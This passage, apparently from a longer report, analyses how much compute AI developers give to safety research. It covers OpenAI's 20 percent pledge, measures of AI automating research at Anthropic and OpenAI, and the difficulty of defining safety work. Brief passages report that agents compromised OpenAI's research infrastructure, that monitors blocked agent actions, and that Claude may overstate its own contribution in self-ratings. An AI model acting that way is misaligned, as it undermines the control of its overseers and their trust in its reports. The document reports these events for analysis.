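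The account includes no exact figure, and "nowhere near 20 percent" could mean 10 percent or half a percent. If OpenAI had promised the team 20 percent every year, it broke the promise in the first year. If it had promised 5 percent a year, the published evidence does not show whether it fell short. If it had planned to provide most of the compute in the fourth year, it could refuse every extra request in the first and still be on schedule. The pledge's wording permits this last reading, but it is hard to believe that OpenAI meant this in 2023.

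The team did complete some research. Its best-known paper, from December 2023, tested whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems smarter than themselves. The stronger model learned from the weaker one's flawed labels and often outperformed it, though usually not by as much as it could have with correct labels. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

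### OpenAI's first response

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a joint post. They thanked him and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. The passages that Kahn quotes do not address the chips. They described an approach based on a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing, and Kahn understood Altman and Brockman to favor testing the models in development over working out how to make much more powerful ones safe.

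This is a defensible view of safety research. Amodei argued, as described in the previous section, that some problems can't be studied until the models that have them exist. But the pledge was based on a different view, that OpenAI should use a fifth of its compute to work on aligning superintelligence years in advance. The company's leaders did not publicly withdraw the pledge, but if they no longer believed this, they had a reason to use the compute elsewhere.

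Later that month OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. OpenAI said the committee's first job was to review the company's processes and policies, which takes meetings and documents, whereas the Superalignment team's job had been to run experiments. Morris (2024), in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, therefore seems wrong to describe the committee as a new team with the same charge as the old one.

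### The promise restated

On July 22, 2024, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues sent Altman a list of questions about safety and employment practices (US Senate letter, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not.

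The senators cited the 2023 announcement but changed its terms. They asked about 20 percent of OpenAI's "computing resources", while the company had promised 20 percent of the compute it had secured by July 2023. They also wrote "AI safety" where OpenAI had written "superintelligence alignment". OpenAI could therefore say yes to a broader question than the one raised by its announcement.

Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that OpenAI had committed at least 20 percent of the computing resources it "had secured" to AI safety over several years, and that it continued to uphold this commitment. He added that OpenAI had "always intended" it to cover safety work throughout the company, rather than the work of a single team. He did not give a number of chips or a current percentage.

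Altman repeated the message on X the next day. As Dataconomy (2024) reproduced the post, he wrote that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company. Set beside each other, the three versions differ in almost every clause:

| | Announcement, July 2023 | Kwon's letter, July 2024 | Altman's post, August 2024 |
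|---|---|---|---|
| How much | 20 percent | At least 20 percent | At least 20 percent |
| Of what | Compute secured to date | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "The computing resources" |
| Over what period | The next four years | A multi-year period | Not stated |
| For what purpose | Superintelligence alignment | AI safety | Safety efforts |
| By whom | A new team, with many others expected to contribute | The whole company | The whole company |

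Kwon had a point about who was to get the compute. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never formally promised the compute to one team alone. But the company had named that team as its main bet, and Kahn's sources said the team had trouble getting chips at all. Kwon's explanation would be more credible if OpenAI had named the other teams that were using the compute for superintelligence alignment.

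The change of purpose matters more, and little in the 2023 text supports it. "Safety efforts" can include filtering ChatGPT's output, testing a new model before release, and perhaps training on human ratings. OpenAI did all of this before the pledge, and in 2023 it described the new team's work as an addition to such efforts. A company could reach 20 percent by defining the term broadly enough and relabeling existing work.

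Altman's version is stronger in one respect, because it omits "secured to date" and so reads most naturally as a promise of a fifth of all OpenAI's compute. At the end of 2024, that would have been about 77,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times a fifth of the 2023 stock. But he presented it as a repetition of the earlier promise, so he probably did not mean to enlarge it.

News reports made the wording even less precise. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) described the commitment as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources, without the qualification Kwon had kept. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* changed Altman's "at least 20%" to "up to 20%", which a company could satisfy without allocating any compute.

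### Since the summer of 2024

The researchers who might have used the compute kept leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, estimated that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI were gone by late August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*).

In October 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which had studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at many tasks) and what to do about them. In February 2026 it closed the Mission Alignment team, whose task was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, not to do technical alignment work.

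These two closings are weak evidence about the 20 percent pledge. Teams that study policy or explain a mission need few chips, so OpenAI could close both without changing safety's share of compute much. Alignment research at OpenAI also continued after the Superalignment team ended. Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described a continuing program in his 2026 essay. But the company no longer has the team whose leaders had announced the pledge and had the strongest reason to ask for the chips.

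A lawsuit might have revealed the compute figures. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused Altman and others of betraying the company's nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the case narrow, telling the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to AP's *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

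The testimony closest to the subject came from Rosie Campbell, a former member of the AGI Readiness team, though Piedmont Exedra's report of it doesn't mention the 20 percent. According to the report, she said that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, and that after it closed the AGI Readiness and Superalignment teams, she saw no opportunity there to do the work she wanted. The report also says she learned of both closings at the end of 2024, but OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment that May, so the date is probably wrong for one of them.

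OpenAI's need for huge amounts of compute has been a standard justification for its deals with Microsoft and other investors. Under cross-examination, Campbell agreed that commercial AI products required that much compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". In 2023, Sutskever and Leike had assumed that alignment, at least, would need it, because their plan depended on running large numbers of automated researchers.

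In May the jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers had argued that Musk sued too late, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI kept its promises about safety, and the jury did not have to rule on the compute pledge.

OpenAI does not appear to have ever published an account of the 20 percent. Such an account would have to include how much compute the company had secured in July 2023, how much it has since used for safety, and which projects it counts as safety work. Without the July 2023 figure, outsiders cannot work out how many chips the pledge was for.

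The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI still has time, and growth has made the original promise very easy to keep. Suppose again that the pledge covered the chips in use at the end of 2023. At 5 percent a year, the whole commitment comes to 20,600 chip-years, which all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could supply in a little over four days. At 20 percent a year, it would take them about 17 days. OpenAI may well have done that much safety research already, if it counts safety work of every kind. A fifth of all its compute, which Altman seems to promise in his post, would take those chips 73 days of every year.

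## What do developers report about AI doing their research?

When OpenAI made its pledge in 2023, the automated researchers it hoped to run on those chips did not exist. Three years later, OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI models do a large part of their research work. They cite code counts, staff polls, agent hours and ratings of how independently the models work. This evidence indicates roughly how much model labor the two companies have, but very little of it separates safety research from capability research.

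### Four-fifths of the code

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent. The 80 percent covers finished code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have estimated that the share is 90 percent or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

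A company can have AI write most of its code without getting much more research done. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code with very little value.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculates that if engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needed as much planning, discussion and testing as before, they could produce only twice as much code even if coding took no time at all. Under the same assumption about how engineers used to spend their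 time, an eightfold rise means that each line now gets at most a quarter of the time it used to get for other work. AI may have made some of that work faster, but some of the extra code is probably code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Kwa was writing in his own name, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his modeling.

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from across its research teams about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

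The company published one median for all 130 respondents. If 20 of them worked on safety, all 20 could have reported no gain and the median could still have been four.

### What would a fourfold gain mean?

In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research distinguishes several very different meanings of "four times as productive." It can mean that AI helps as much as having everyone at the company work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. It can also mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is worth much less. Or it can mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

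That third meaning can make the gain look enormous. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not have happened without AI, so the fixes did not save the company four years of staff time.

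Redwood's own guess for Mythos Preview, which it made with low confidence, is that AI helped about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. It also thinks that well-informed Anthropic employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. To convert a labor speed-up into faster AI progress, Redwood uses a simple formula in which L is the speed-up of labor and C is the growth factor of experiment compute:

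pace of research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Redwood attributes about two thirds of AI progress to research of this kind and one third to larger training runs, which do not depend on how fast staff work. With experiment compute held fixed, the overall pace is therefore ⅔ × L^0.55 + ⅓. Redwood is unsure of the 0.55 weight on labor and also finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table applies all three weights to Redwood's own guess, the March poll and the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff reported in October 2026.

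| Speed-up of labor | Overall pace, labor weight 0.3 | Overall pace, labor weight 0.55 | Overall pace, labor weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 4x | 1.3x | 1.8x | 2.1x |
| 12x | 1.7x | 2.9x | 4.1x |

Anthropic treats a doubling of overall progress as a "dramatic acceleration" when it assesses the risks of automated research. Mythos Preview's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, put the uplift needed for a doubling at roughly ten times what the company had observed, or about 40x if it had observed fourfold uplift. Redwood thinks a little over 5x would be enough, and by its account the AI Futures Project's model requires about 8x. Anthropic may have meant only that staff would have to report 40x in its poll, which is a different claim if they tend to overestimate. Redwood complained that nobody outside the company could tell which claim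 it was making.

METR had similar complaints about an earlier Anthropic survey of model use. In its May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR found that the survey provided little evidence for Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which took account of changes Anthropic planned to make, repeated that objection.

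Controlled experiments would be better evidence than surveys, but they have become hard to run. To measure what AI adds, researchers need people to do some tasks without it, and many participants now refuse or leave out tasks they don't want to do without AI. One developer told METR (2026) that "my head's going to explode" from doing too much the old way. If participants hold back the tasks AI helps with most, the experiment will probably underestimate the benefit. METR has considered shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay for participants.

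### Work that Claude "leads"

In September 2026 Anthropic published a different kind of measure, a prototype R&D Automation Index that rates how much of each piece of work AI does. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI. At AL0, AI has no part in the work. At AL3, it collaborates, doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. At AL5, it works with no person involved.

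In the earlier example of testing whether a training-data filter makes a model less deceptive, a researcher at AL3 would tell the agent which models to train, look at the results and decide on the next run. At AL4 the researcher would ask whether the filter works and check on the agent occasionally. At AL5 the agent would itself notice the deception problem, come up with the filter, test it and put it into use.

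Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint reported that more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, so people still closely directed at least 64 percent of it. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, although a running agent may accomplish little.

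Anthropic had its own Claude models produce the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. This is practical with so many records, but Claude may overstate its own contribution, and Slack messages leave out thinking that nobody wrote down. The result also depends on how much weight a ten-minute fix gets compared with a three-month project. The rise since February is somewhat more informative than the level, provided that Anthropic rated both months the same way and staff did not just start writing more about their agents.

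Anthropic's other tests suggest which work Claude can lead. In one, a model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model, with fixed checks for correctness. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic selected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed a model the work up to that point, and asked what it would do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. The selection favored the model, since the researcher had chosen badly in every case. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the models' suggestions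 won only about 20 percent of the time.

These results are consistent with the worry that AI will first speed up tasks that can be scored. They don't show that safety research is falling behind, because some safety work can be scored too. For example, Anthropic's agents have done well on an alignment problem with a clear measure of success, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

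### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI said in 2025 that it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026, and on September 6 it said it had reached that goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

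OpenAI measured agent labor in hours. In mid-August, its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. That is about 25 agent-hours, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, agents had worked fewer total hours than humans. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly warns against reading the figure as the number of researchers that agents could replace. The figure also depends on the agents' speed, since a model that did the same work in half the time would lower it.

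Agents still needed considerable help. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed what researchers asked, leaving out sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. This is consistent with the claim about tasks lasting a few days, since OpenAI's intern works under human direction, but the word "automated" somewhat overstates the agents' independence.

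Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and infrastructure staff. Safety's share of the agents' work could therefore depend heavily on a small number of people. If safety researchers were 15 percent of the staff but included few of the heaviest users, they would account for well under 15 percent of that work. OpenAI gives no figures by team.

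It did sort the agents' output by type of work, using an Epoch AI taxonomy with six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. In January the agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August they were doing more of every type of work, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs, though high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. The taxonomy classifies work by activity, not purpose, so monitoring a training run counts the same whether the run is meant to make a model better at hacking or to stop it from hacking.

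OpenAI researchers also ran more experiments each in August than in any other month since tracking began in January 2025. The company cautions that its compute grew significantly over that time, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measures of activity cannot show how much faster research goes. METR tried to measure the speedup from inside Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but received free use of Anthropic's models. It held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

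METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, and METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. The estimates vary a good deal with the method:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
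|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2x, plausibly 1.3x to 3x |
| Index for Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Index when other developers' models are included | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7x |

The 1.4 figure fits poorly with the main result. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its index showed, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. The first explanation would mean that the recent acceleration was smaller. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate real improvement. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly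 Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. "About twice as fast" is a reasonable best guess, but a much smaller speed-up would not be surprising.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions were still less important. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate.

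Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect in informal Slack polls. Those using the newest internal model estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not translate directly into faster progress for the company.

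The staff could nevertheless be right. With Redwood's main weight on labor, an overall pace of 1.8 corresponds to everyone working about four times as fast, so 12 would be three times too high. But with a weight of 0.3, a twelvefold speed-up of labor raises the overall pace to only 1.7. The gap between the polls and the benchmarks could mean that people overrate their own gains, or that labor matters less to AI progress than Redwood supposes. If labor does matter less, a developer could move many agents from capability to safety research without slowing capability progress much.

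Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to redact anything not yet public, and that it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this makes the report harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up would expose commercial secrets and show others how to go faster. The second reason is a genuine safety concern, though it coincides with the company's commercial interest.

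METR's other report of the same day shows why access matters. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was accurate as a central estimate, but few readers would have guessed how close to two the estimate was. METR said the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk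 Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### How much of the work is safety research?

METR measured the pace of capability progress. Safety research has no comparable index, so nobody knows whether its pace also doubled. If its pace rose only one and a half times, Anthropic would be doing a quarter less safety research per capability level than before, unless it also gave safety a larger share of its research capacity.

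The automation index doesn't settle this either. Safety research used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in a sample week in July. If it also made up 6 percent of the work in the index, the total would be 26 percent whether Claude led all of the safety work and 21 percent of the rest, or none of the safety work and 28 percent of the rest.

AI might speed up safety research more than capability research if safety depends more on labor and less on experiments. Under Redwood's formula for research alone, a fourfold speed-up of labor multiplies output by 2.1 with a labor weight of 0.55 and by 2.6 with a weight of 0.7. The second weight may be more accurate for safety work that uses few chips. But this comparison assumes that AI speeds up safety and capability researchers' labor equally, which is doubtful if safety researchers spend more time on judgments that agents cannot yet make.

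Anthropic has data that could narrow this down. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw internal surveys of self-reported uplift by team. Separate medians for safety and capability teams would share the weaknesses of all such surveys, but any overestimation probably occurs on both kinds of team, so the comparison might be more reliable than either number. Publishing it seems unlikely to help a competitor. Developers could also ask their teams better questions, such as those in METR's larger survey of AI users (2026), which covered their type of work, how they divide their time and how much they use AI for each activity.

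OpenAI has classified a small part of its research by purpose. On July 20, 2026, it temporarily shut down the service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the service under tighter restrictions. From then until August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments (training by trial and error) on models in the class of Astra, its strongest model, went to testing safety and security improvements.

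On August 7, OpenAI restricted Astra further because of its possible hacking abilities. In the following week, compute for such experiments on Astra-class models fell 59 percent, while compute for other models rose 17 percent. The increase made up for about 85 percent of the decline, so the total fell about 2 percent. OpenAI takes this as a sign that researchers quickly find other uses for compute that new controls free up. It did not report how much of the moved compute, if any, went to safety research.

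## How much compute goes to safety research now?

Anthropic appears to have published the most specific figure of any developer. In September 2026 it estimated that safety work had used about 6 percent of its research compute during one week in July. That is roughly 4 percent of all the compute Anthropic used that week, including for serving customers. A different definition of safety could change both numbers considerably, and outsiders can't easily check either.

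### One week in July

Anthropic released the estimate with its automation index, in a report meant to show the public how fast AI development is moving inside the company. The week ran from July 13 to July 20, according to Mint. Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves) as safety work.

The company probably could not look the number up. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes the registration statement that Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which it plans and assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". When a company manages its chips that way, someone has to label the jobs to find out how much compute went to safety. Gan describes the labels behind the 6 percent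 as best-effort.

Jobs that are hard to label could change the estimate a lot. Suppose 6 percent of research compute were labeled as safety, 84 percent as other work, and 10 percent as unclear. Safety's share would be 6 percent if Anthropic counted all the unclear jobs as other work, 6.7 percent if it excluded them, and 16 percent if they all turned out to be safety research. Business Today reports that Anthropic calls its estimate conservative, which would fit with leaving doubtful jobs out of the safety count.

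A week is also a short sample. If a big training run takes a quarter of the research chips for a month, and every other project gives up a quarter of its chips, safety's share drops from 6 to 4.5 percent without anyone deciding to do less safety research. A week of heavy testing before a release would raise the figure.

A single week also cannot show a trend. Anthropic spent $1.39 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025 and $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026, so a constant safety share would have meant about four times as much compute for safety research. If the share had halved, safety research would still have received about twice as much compute, so the company's claim that safety compute had doubled and a critic's claim that its share had halved could both be true.

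Anthropic says it expects its figures would shift if developers coordinated on slowing down, which suggests that it sees the current division partly as a result of competition. It also plans to have outside evaluators track these measurements from inside the company, which could eventually extend the data beyond a single week.

### What does the 12 percent measure?

Anthropic published a second figure, 12 percent, and news reports disagree about what it means. Business Today and Mint report that safety received about 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research, twice its share of research compute overall. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, seems to have understood it the same way, since she gives safety's share as 6 to 12 percent depending on the type of research. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research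 Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research made up 12 percent of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety's share at all.

The majority reading is more likely, though three news reports are little better evidence than one if their writers relied on each other. If that reading is right, AI-driven research used at most half of Anthropic's research compute, because otherwise its safety part alone would have exceeded 6 percent of the total. If AI-driven research used a quarter, safety would have had 12 percent of that quarter and 4 percent of the rest.

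One explanation for such a gap is that safety researchers hand more of their work to agents than capability researchers do, which would be mildly encouraging. Another is that capability research includes the largest training runs, and that Anthropic does not class most of those as AI-driven. Excluding them from the total for agents would raise safety's share of that total.

### From research compute to all compute

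Anthropic's registration statement allows the 6 percent to be compared with the company's total compute spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. The filing reports costs by accounting category, not by how the chips were used, so outsiders can only calculate limits on how much went to each use. Gan calculates that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026.

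The remainder covers research and model development, but also Anthropic's everyday use of Claude and use by free users. Tom's Hardware estimates that free users cost up to $640 million in the first half of 2026, and uses that figure to calculate that everything else makes up 66 percent or more. Epoch AI estimated that research took about 60 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025.

The last column of this table multiplies each figure by the 6 percent figure from one week in July 2026. That week falls outside all of the periods shown.

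| Part of Anthropic's compute spending treated as research | Size of that part | 6 percent of it, as a share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 | About 60% | 3.6% |
| Everything except paying customers, 2025 | At least 62% | 3.7% |
| Everything except paying and free users, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | 4.0% |
| Everything except paying customers, first half of 2026 | At least 73% | 4.4% |

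The choice of row changes the result little, so "about 4 percent" is a fair summary. It may be slightly too high, because some internal use is not research, such as a salesperson asking Claude to draft an email. The filing also measures dollars, while Anthropic may have measured the 6 percent in something else, such as hours of chip time.

If the July week was typical of the half-year, 4 percent of the bill would be about $360 million, or $14 million a week. That would be a lot for a university to spend on safety research, and it is about 2 percent of Anthropic's revenue over the same six months.

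A small share of a developer's compute can still be a large number of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic was using the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 4 percent of that is about 48,000. The most natural way to quantify OpenAI's 20 percent pledge is to take a fifth of the chips it was using at the end of 2023, which is about 20,600. So a developer that gives safety 4 percent today may be using more than twice as many chips for it as OpenAI's pledge would have required. The number of chips matters to anyone who wants to run a particular experiment that needs a lot of compute, but it matters much less for the ratio of safety research to capability research.

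The share of OpenAI's compute spending that went to research rather than customers fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, according to Gan's account of Epoch AI's figures. If OpenAI had given safety a constant 6 percent of research compute (a number borrowed from Anthropic purely for illustration), safety's share of all its compute would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 percent. Anthropic seems to have moved in the opposite direction, devoting a smaller share of its spending to paying customers in 2026 than in 2025.

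### What the other developers disclose

OpenAI claimed in 2024 that safety's share of its compute was at least 20 percent, but it didn't give a current figure or list the work it had counted. The company's report on experiments with its strongest models in summer 2026 omits how much compute those experiments used, so readers can't calculate a safety share from it either.

According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have directly disclosed its compute capacity over time, which it did in terms of electrical power. For Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, Epoch AI has to estimate even the total. Its estimate for DeepMind ranges from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, mostly because it is unsure how much of Google's compute the lab gets. Meta's range is similarly wide for similar reasons. So if either company announced that 10 percent of its AI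 lab's compute went to safety, outsiders could not say within a factor of two how many chips that was.

Summing Epoch AI's median estimates gives Anthropic about a fifth of the compute that these five developers were using at the end of 2025. Its 6 percent therefore describes only a small part of the industry's research, and the other four may not resemble it. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and a developer with an embarrassing figure has little reason to publish it. Both points suggest that the first published share is more likely to be high than typical. The main evidence against this is OpenAI's claim of 20 percent, which may be based on a much broader definition.

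### What counts as safety research?

Ghaffary writes in Bloomberg that the 6 to 12 percent went toward "safety monitoring". Monitoring usually means watching models while they work, and it was not on Anthropic's list. The mistake is easy to make, and it shows that readers learn little from a safety share without seeing the list of what it counts.

Reasonable people could disagree about whether to count several large kinds of work:

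| Work | Why count it | Why leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human ratings | It teaches a model to refuse harmful requests | It also makes the model far more useful, so a developer would do it anyway |
| Misuse filters | They stop people from getting dangerous help | Running them on customers' messages is part of serving customers |
| Dangerous-capability tests | They show when a model needs stronger protections | They leave the model as it was, and also measure how skilled it is |
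| Monitoring of agents | It can stop a harmful action before it happens | It grows with the number of agents, whatever they are working on |

A misuse filter is typically a second model that reads requests or answers and blocks the dangerous ones. Designing and training it uses research compute. Once in service, it may read millions of messages a day, and the compute for that belongs with the compute used to serve customers. A developer could therefore use a lot of compute on filters, with almost none of it appearing in safety's share of research compute.

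Dangerous-capability tests are also hard to classify because their results would be useful to a capability team. To find out whether a model could break into a company's network, testers have to get its best performance out of it, which can mean giving it better tools or extra training. The tests still belong under safety if the developer uses them to decide what protections a model needs, and most definitions include them. But a developer that only ran tests, and never changed a model because of them, would have compute counted as safety research without making its models safer.

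Monitoring may be the most important case because it could become very large. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents in August 2026 and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People saw about 50 of those.

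Monitoring agents requires inference compute, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. If monitoring uses a tenth as much compute as the agents do, a developer that adds 10,000 agents to capability research also adds monitoring equal to the compute of 1,000 agents. If that monitoring is counted as safety research, the company's safety compute rises because its capability research grew. A developer that runs tens of thousands of agents without monitoring would be reckless, but monitoring mostly protects against the agents running now. It adds to knowledge about later models only when somebody studies what it catches.

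A hypothetical developer with 100 units of research compute uses 4 for interpretability and for alignment experiments that have no commercial use, 2 for dangerous-capability tests, 1 for training misuse filters, 3 for monitoring its agents and 12 for training on human ratings. Depending on what it counts as safety, it could report a share of 4 percent for the interpretability and alignment work alone, 6 percent with the tests, 10 percent with the filters and monitoring as well, or 22 percent with all five.

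It is unclear where Anthropic's figure falls in a range like this, because "alignment", one of its three categories, could include all of the training on human ratings. The company calls its estimate conservative, so it probably left most of that training out, but a statement from Anthropic would be better evidence than this inference.

### When safety research makes models stronger

A computing job labeled as safety research can still bring the next capability level closer, an effect called capability spillover. This problem is more or less serious depending on how much of the compute goes to safety.

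With linear returns, the amount of safety research done per capability level is proportional to

s / (1 − s + ps)

where s is safety's share, and p is how much a unit of safety research advances capability compared with a unit of capability research. If p is zero, this is the formula from before. At p = ½, a developer with a 6 percent safety share gets about 3 percent less safety research per level than it would without spillover, which hardly matters. At a 20 percent share it gets 11 percent less.

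Some safety research could have a p above 1, meaning that it advances capabilities more than the same amount of capabilities research would. Training on human ratings may have been an example. At p = 3, spillover reduces safety research per level of capability by 16 percent for the developer with a 6 percent safety share and by 43 percent for the one with a 20 percent share. Raising the share from 6 to 20 percent would still multiply safety research per level by 2.7, compared with 3.9 without spillover. In this simple model, spillover reduces the benefit of a larger safety share but never makes a larger share harmful.

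Gan finds that spillover matters in a different way. He imagines a regulator who must set how a developer divides its research capacity between safety and capabilities before knowing how safety research works. He compares 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its results carry over to stronger models, or whether it also advances capability. For each, he asks how much higher the risk of catastrophe is than if the regulator had known the truth and chosen accordingly.

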